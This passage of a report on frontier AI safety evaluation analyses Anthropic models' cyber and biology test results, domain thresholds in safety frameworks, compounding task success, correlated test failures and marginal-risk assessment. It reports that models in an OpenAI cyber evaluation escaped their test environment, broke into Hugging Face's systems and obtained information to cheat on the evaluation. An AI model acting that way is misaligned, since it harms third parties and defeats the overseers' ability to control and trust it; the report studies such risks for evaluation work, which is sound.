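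Epoch AI's article does not include this calculation. It also gives no lead for Opus 4.7 and appeared before Opus 5, so we have only rough comparisons for those two models. Opus 4.7 was on the general trend, but two of its cyber scores stayed flat. Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 in general capability but behind it in exploits. Both look somewhat weaker at cyber tasks than their general capability would suggest, as we would expect if Anthropic's training choices had some effect. But if the Mythos models are unusually strong at cyber tasks for some other reason, the Opus models only look weak by comparison.

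Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at *finding* flaws. Twenty-one organisations together recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to help find flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much use. In curl, a widely used program that earlier AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Models may have improved gradually at finding flaws as they got better at coding, and later improved sharply at exploiting them.

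### The missing comparison

Like most successive releases, these models differ in more than one way. Even Opus 4.7, a direct upgrade of Opus 4.6, splits text into tokens differently and does more reasoning at high effort settings. Either change could affect its coding and cyber scores.

A proper test would use leave-one-out training to compare versions of a model trained with and without security tasks. Suppose the version with security training scores 80 on cyber tasks and 90 on coding. If the version without it scores 50 and 90, the developer can hold back much of the cyber skill with no measured loss in coding. If it scores 78 and 90, almost all the cyber skill comes from the rest of the training, and leaving out security tasks achieves little. Anthropic has not published such a comparison for any of these models.

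Most of the figures also come from Anthropic, and small changes in method make them hard to compare between documents. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6 per cent in figures Epoch AI took from the Mythos 5 launch, but 24.4 per cent in the Opus 5 system card, which used nine of the benchmark's challenges. In another test in that card, each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. AISI's results are more independent, but they come from few attempts and, for Opus 5, from checkpoints earlier than the released version.

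Anthropic saves snapshots during training, so it might be able to provide some of the missing evidence without training another model. If it began trying to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill at a distinct stage, it could publish the cyber and coding scores from just before and after that stage.

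## Do separate test results add up to a verdict on the whole model?

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 5 covered the whole model, but the evidence came from separate tests of biology, hacking, AI research and general conduct. Developers set out how they will manage severe risks in safety frameworks, which mostly define a threshold for each domain. A developer can release a model if it stays below every threshold or has adequate safeguards for each one it reaches.

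### A threshold for each risk

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A model crosses another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic assesses the risk from misaligned models separately and reports hacking skill outside the RSP evaluations.

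The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) offers a template for risk frameworks, based mainly on the Code, in which developers judge each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk. But developers choose and justify their own criteria, so two companies could reach different overall verdicts from the same results.

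Dividing risk by domain makes sense for two reasons. A company can commit to a specific response if a model reaches a certain level of biological skill, whereas a threshold for danger in general would be hard to define or test. Each domain also needs its own specialists. Anthropic developed its virology tests with biosecurity organisations such as SecureBio and compared its models' RNA designs with the work of 57 people skilled in both biology and machine learning, but few of these specialists could judge an attack on a web browser.

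The remedies differ too. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but this does nothing to stop hacking. Anthropic can exempt verified security workers from its cyber restrictions while keeping its biology restrictions.

Danger also grows at different speeds in different domains. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that hacking takes place entirely on computers and that training favours easy-to-check skills such as coding. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory work, and nuclear weapons require fissile material. A warning based on a single danger score would therefore come too late for hacking or too early for nuclear weapons.

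In practice the thresholds are less clear than they look. Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats recent models as if they had. It also reworded CB-2 shortly before releasing Opus 4.8, describing the change as a clarification. The criterion used to be whether a model could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and is now whether it could substitute for leading experts.

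### Small gains that multiply

Good results on separate parts of a task can hide a large change in performance on the whole task, as in the 20-step exploit. If a model completes each of a task's *n* independent steps with probability *p* and cannot retry, its chance of completing the task is *p*ⁿ. The table uses 32 steps, the number in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

| Success at each step | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry per step |
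|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% |

An evaluator who tested only single steps would see a gain of seven percentage points, but without retries, the stronger model would be eleven times as likely as the weaker one to complete the attack. The single-step test also wouldn't show that the weaker model would succeed most of the time with one retry per step.

The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently matters just as much. Suppose a model fails every step in one run out of ten and none in the other nine. It succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, but it also completes the whole task 90 per cent of the time, instead of 3 per cent. If the model fails at least one step in every run, but not always the same one, it could still succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time and never complete the task. Evaluators therefore have to run the whole task, as AISI does.

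ExploitBench shows a similar effect with real models. It divides attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into 16 stages that a program can check. Opus 4.8 reached 40 per cent of the stages and Opus 5 reached 70 per cent, but Opus 5 completed about fifty times as many attacks, with each model making 410 attempts.

Risks that are tested separately can also make each other worse. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS treats the incident as a case of dangerous capability and misalignment increasing each other's risk. To escape, the models had to ignore the limits of the test, and they probably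 also needed to be good at hacking.

Suppose the chance that a model tries an unauthorised attack during a task rises from 1 to 4 per cent, and the chance that such an attack succeeds rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The alignment report and the cyber report each describe a fourfold increase. But the chance of a successful unauthorised attack rises sixteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.8 per cent, and neither report contains that figure.

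### Tests that fail together

Suppose a model is dangerous in five domains, and the test in each one wrongly clears such a model 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test misses a danger is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. The chance that all five do is only 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. So a series of fairly reliable tests can easily miss one danger, even though it is very unlikely to miss all of them.

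If instead every error has the same cause, such as weak prompting or the model detecting that it is being tested, the tests are either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one error falls from 23 to 5 per cent, but the chance that all five are wrong rises from one in three million to 5 per cent.

This changes how much an evaluator can learn from agreement between tests. Suppose the model is equally likely to be dangerous in all five domains or in none, and a safe model always passes. After one pass, the probability of danger is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 per cent. Four more passes reduce it almost to zero if the errors are independent, but if the errors all have the same cause, it stays at 4.8 per cent however many tests the model passes.

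Real tests are probably somewhere in between, but even a small shared weakness has a large effect. If one cause spoils all five tests 1 per cent of the time, the chance that they all wrongly clear the model is at least 1 per cent, about 30,000 times what it would be if their errors were independent.

Jin and colleagues found that the same factor affected two safety scores in FUSE, their evaluation of chemical and biological risk. Three Claude models returned empty replies in 68 to 79 per cent of conversational turns, apparently because a filter outside the model had removed the text. FUSE counts an empty reply as safe when measuring both resistance to repeated requests and how often a model withholds help on single ones. If someone bypassed the filter, both scores could fall together.

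The filter made a big difference for Claude Opus 4, which scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance overall but only 69.4 in conversations with no empty replies. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scored above 98 in such conversations, so these two models seem to resist well even without the filter. But only a minority of conversations had no empty replies, and the filter may not have intervened in those because they were less dangerous.

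If four tests all depend on the same prompting method, an evaluator may learn more from a fifth test with different weaknesses than from another of the same kind. For example, specialists could use their own methods to try to get dangerous help from the model.

### Judging a model by a stronger one

Thorough testing takes time and scarce experts, so developers sometimes infer a model's risk in one domain from its overall rank. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 4.8. It left out red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and trials with human participants. Its reason was that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview, which had undergone the full set of tests without reaching CB-2. For AI research, Anthropic noted that Opus 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview on the company's general index and concluded that its earlier findings "carry over directly".

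Opus 4.8 nevertheless did better than Mythos Preview on two of the automated biology tests. In one, models had to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview.

In the other test, models predicted how well RNA sequences would perform. The correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.79 for Opus 4.8 and 0.77 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that a real project would develop only the best sequences, so it added a measure limited to the top 5 per cent. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.03 and Mythos Preview scored 0.21.

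Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic offered them for results that contradicted the expected ranking. A fault that made Opus 4.8 look *weaker* than Mythos Preview would have produced results that fit the ranking, so it would have been easier to overlook.

The conclusion about chemistry rested on less direct evidence, because Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming of Opus 4.8. It relied on what specialists had found with Mythos Preview, automated biology tests and one test of organic chemistry. But scores in biology and chemistry don't always rise or fall together. On FUSE's multiple-choice questions, Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.5 in biology (78.4 against 84.7 per cent) and higher in chemistry (78.6 against 71.2 per cent). Filtering could explain some of this difference, since an empty reply counts as a wrong answer.

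Opus 5's overall rank alone could not support the argument. It scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, but the confidence intervals around both scores were far wider than the difference. On a virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.22.

Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 of helping to develop new weapons, largely because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs. In one, it delivered 17 unranked designs and gave up on making them bind to only one of the two proteins. In the other, it delivered nothing.

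Three runs are very few. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work, and a skilled user might be able to prevent that with better instructions. The experiment may therefore have measured a habit of the model as well as its capability. Anthropic also left out human trials because Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5, even though those trials might have tested that claim.

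This mattered less for safety than it may seem, because Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological and chemical protections as Opus 4.8 and ran a full set of cyber tests instead of inferring the model's hacking skill from its general rank.

### When the inference holds

An inference from overall rank is strongest when the stronger model has passed thorough tests in the domain concerned, skill in that domain follows general capability closely, and the gap between the models is large. Suppose general capability and knowledge of a hazardous subject correlate at 0.85, which is about what Ren and colleagues found for older models. If a new model is half a standard deviation below an old one in general capability, it will still know more about the hazardous subject about 28 per cent of the time. If the gap is two standard deviations, this happens about 1 per cent of the time. (These figures assume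 normally distributed scores, and that the parts of the two models' hazardous knowledge that general capability doesn't predict are independent.)

The independence assumption fails if a developer trains the new model much more heavily in one domain. For example, a cheap model that ranks well below the company's best could surpass it in virology after fine-tuning on virology papers. The inference also fails if the model has weaker safeguards, more powerful tools or more users, which can raise the risk even if the model is no more capable.

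The EU Code relies on the same kind of inference when it exempts a model from outside evaluation for being "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so a low overall rank isn't enough. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison covers benchmark performance and other characteristics such as architecture, and usually only the company that made both models has the necessary information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of a qualifying model also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

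This is safer than judging by overall rank, but it depends on choosing the right benchmarks. Two models could do equally well on multiple-choice virology questions even if only one could plan a long experiment. The exemption also removes the outside testers most likely to notice such a difference.

### When an update needs new tests

A model can change after its assessment, such as through further training or access to new tools. Under the European Commission's Code, a developer carries out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market and repeats it when certain conditions for updating its report apply. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it defines in advance. These can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, how much computation the model uses to answer, who can use it, or what tools it can use. A worrying result can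 lead to wider tests or another full assessment.

The developer need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". This is sensible, since repeating every test after every small change would use up the experts' time. But after retraining a model to refuse hacking requests, a developer may not know whether the model's earlier biology results still apply. Lighter tests in every domain could provide some evidence of whether earlier results still hold.

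Anthropic's RSP has a broader trigger, requiring the company to publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed. It is unclear whether this covers a model that is weaker overall but much better in one domain. Anthropic can also publish an analysis voluntarily.

### Proposals for a combined assessment

FUSE combines results within a domain. Besides knowledge, resistance and severity (how usable a harmful answer is), Jin and colleagues report how often each model withholds help. They don't add these into a total because the units differ and a high score means danger on some measures and safety on others. They do multiply severity by the share of requests that the model answers:

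expected harm = (1 − share of requests withheld) × severity of the answers given.

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request, with an average severity of 69.6 out of 100, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5 per cent of answers, but the rest had an average severity of 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. The two models have nearly the same expected harm for different reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo's developer should teach it to refuse, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's developer might also try to make its answers less useful to an attacker.

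The separate scores also show differences that a knowledge test would miss. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical average knowledge scores, but Claude Opus 4 scored 29.7 points higher on resistance.

FUSE doesn't provide a verdict on a whole model. Its main results cover chemistry and biology, its cyber trial was small and included only three models, and it leaves out long autonomous tasks. Just 304 of its 3,773 knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest are general science. The scores for resistance to misuse and severity of harm come mainly from one judge model, which on average scored resistance 24 points higher and severity 18 points higher than three human experts did. The judge's rankings agreed moderately well with the experts', so FUSE is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

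A simpler proposal is to combine the results of tests made before and after a developer adds safeguards. Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 that most companies reported only one kind. Tests without safeguards show how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and tests with them show how often they work. Without both, it is hard to tell whether a low rate of harmful answers comes from good safeguards or from the model's lack of knowledge. The difference matters because only a model with good safeguards is likely to remain safe as it becomes more capable.

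The marginal-risk approach starts with a particular harm instead of a test score. CSIS recommends asking what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. An evaluator specifies the harmful outcome, the actor and the obstacle the model removes. She then measures how the model changes speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required skill, lists the human and physical barriers that remain, and checks whether the same capability helps defenders.

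Studies in biology show why the remaining barriers matter. In one study cited by CSIS, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 54 per cent of the AI group would have. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages of practical work. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't rule out an effect with newer ones.

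The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares its models with what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models, for example using only the best models available in 2023. A company could instead compare each model with its predecessor. If five successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points, each comparison would show a small increase, but the total would be 20 points.

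A marginal-risk assessment can combine domains if its scenario includes them. To assess an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an evaluator would treat the model itself as the actor. She would need to know its hacking skill from the cyber tests, its willingness to break rules from the alignment tests, and which network it could reach and how that network was set up. A realistic trial of the whole scenario would be better, because multiplying the separate figures assumes that a model is no more willing to break rules when it has the skill to succeed. With either method, the result would apply only to that scenario, not to the many others that nobody had thought of.
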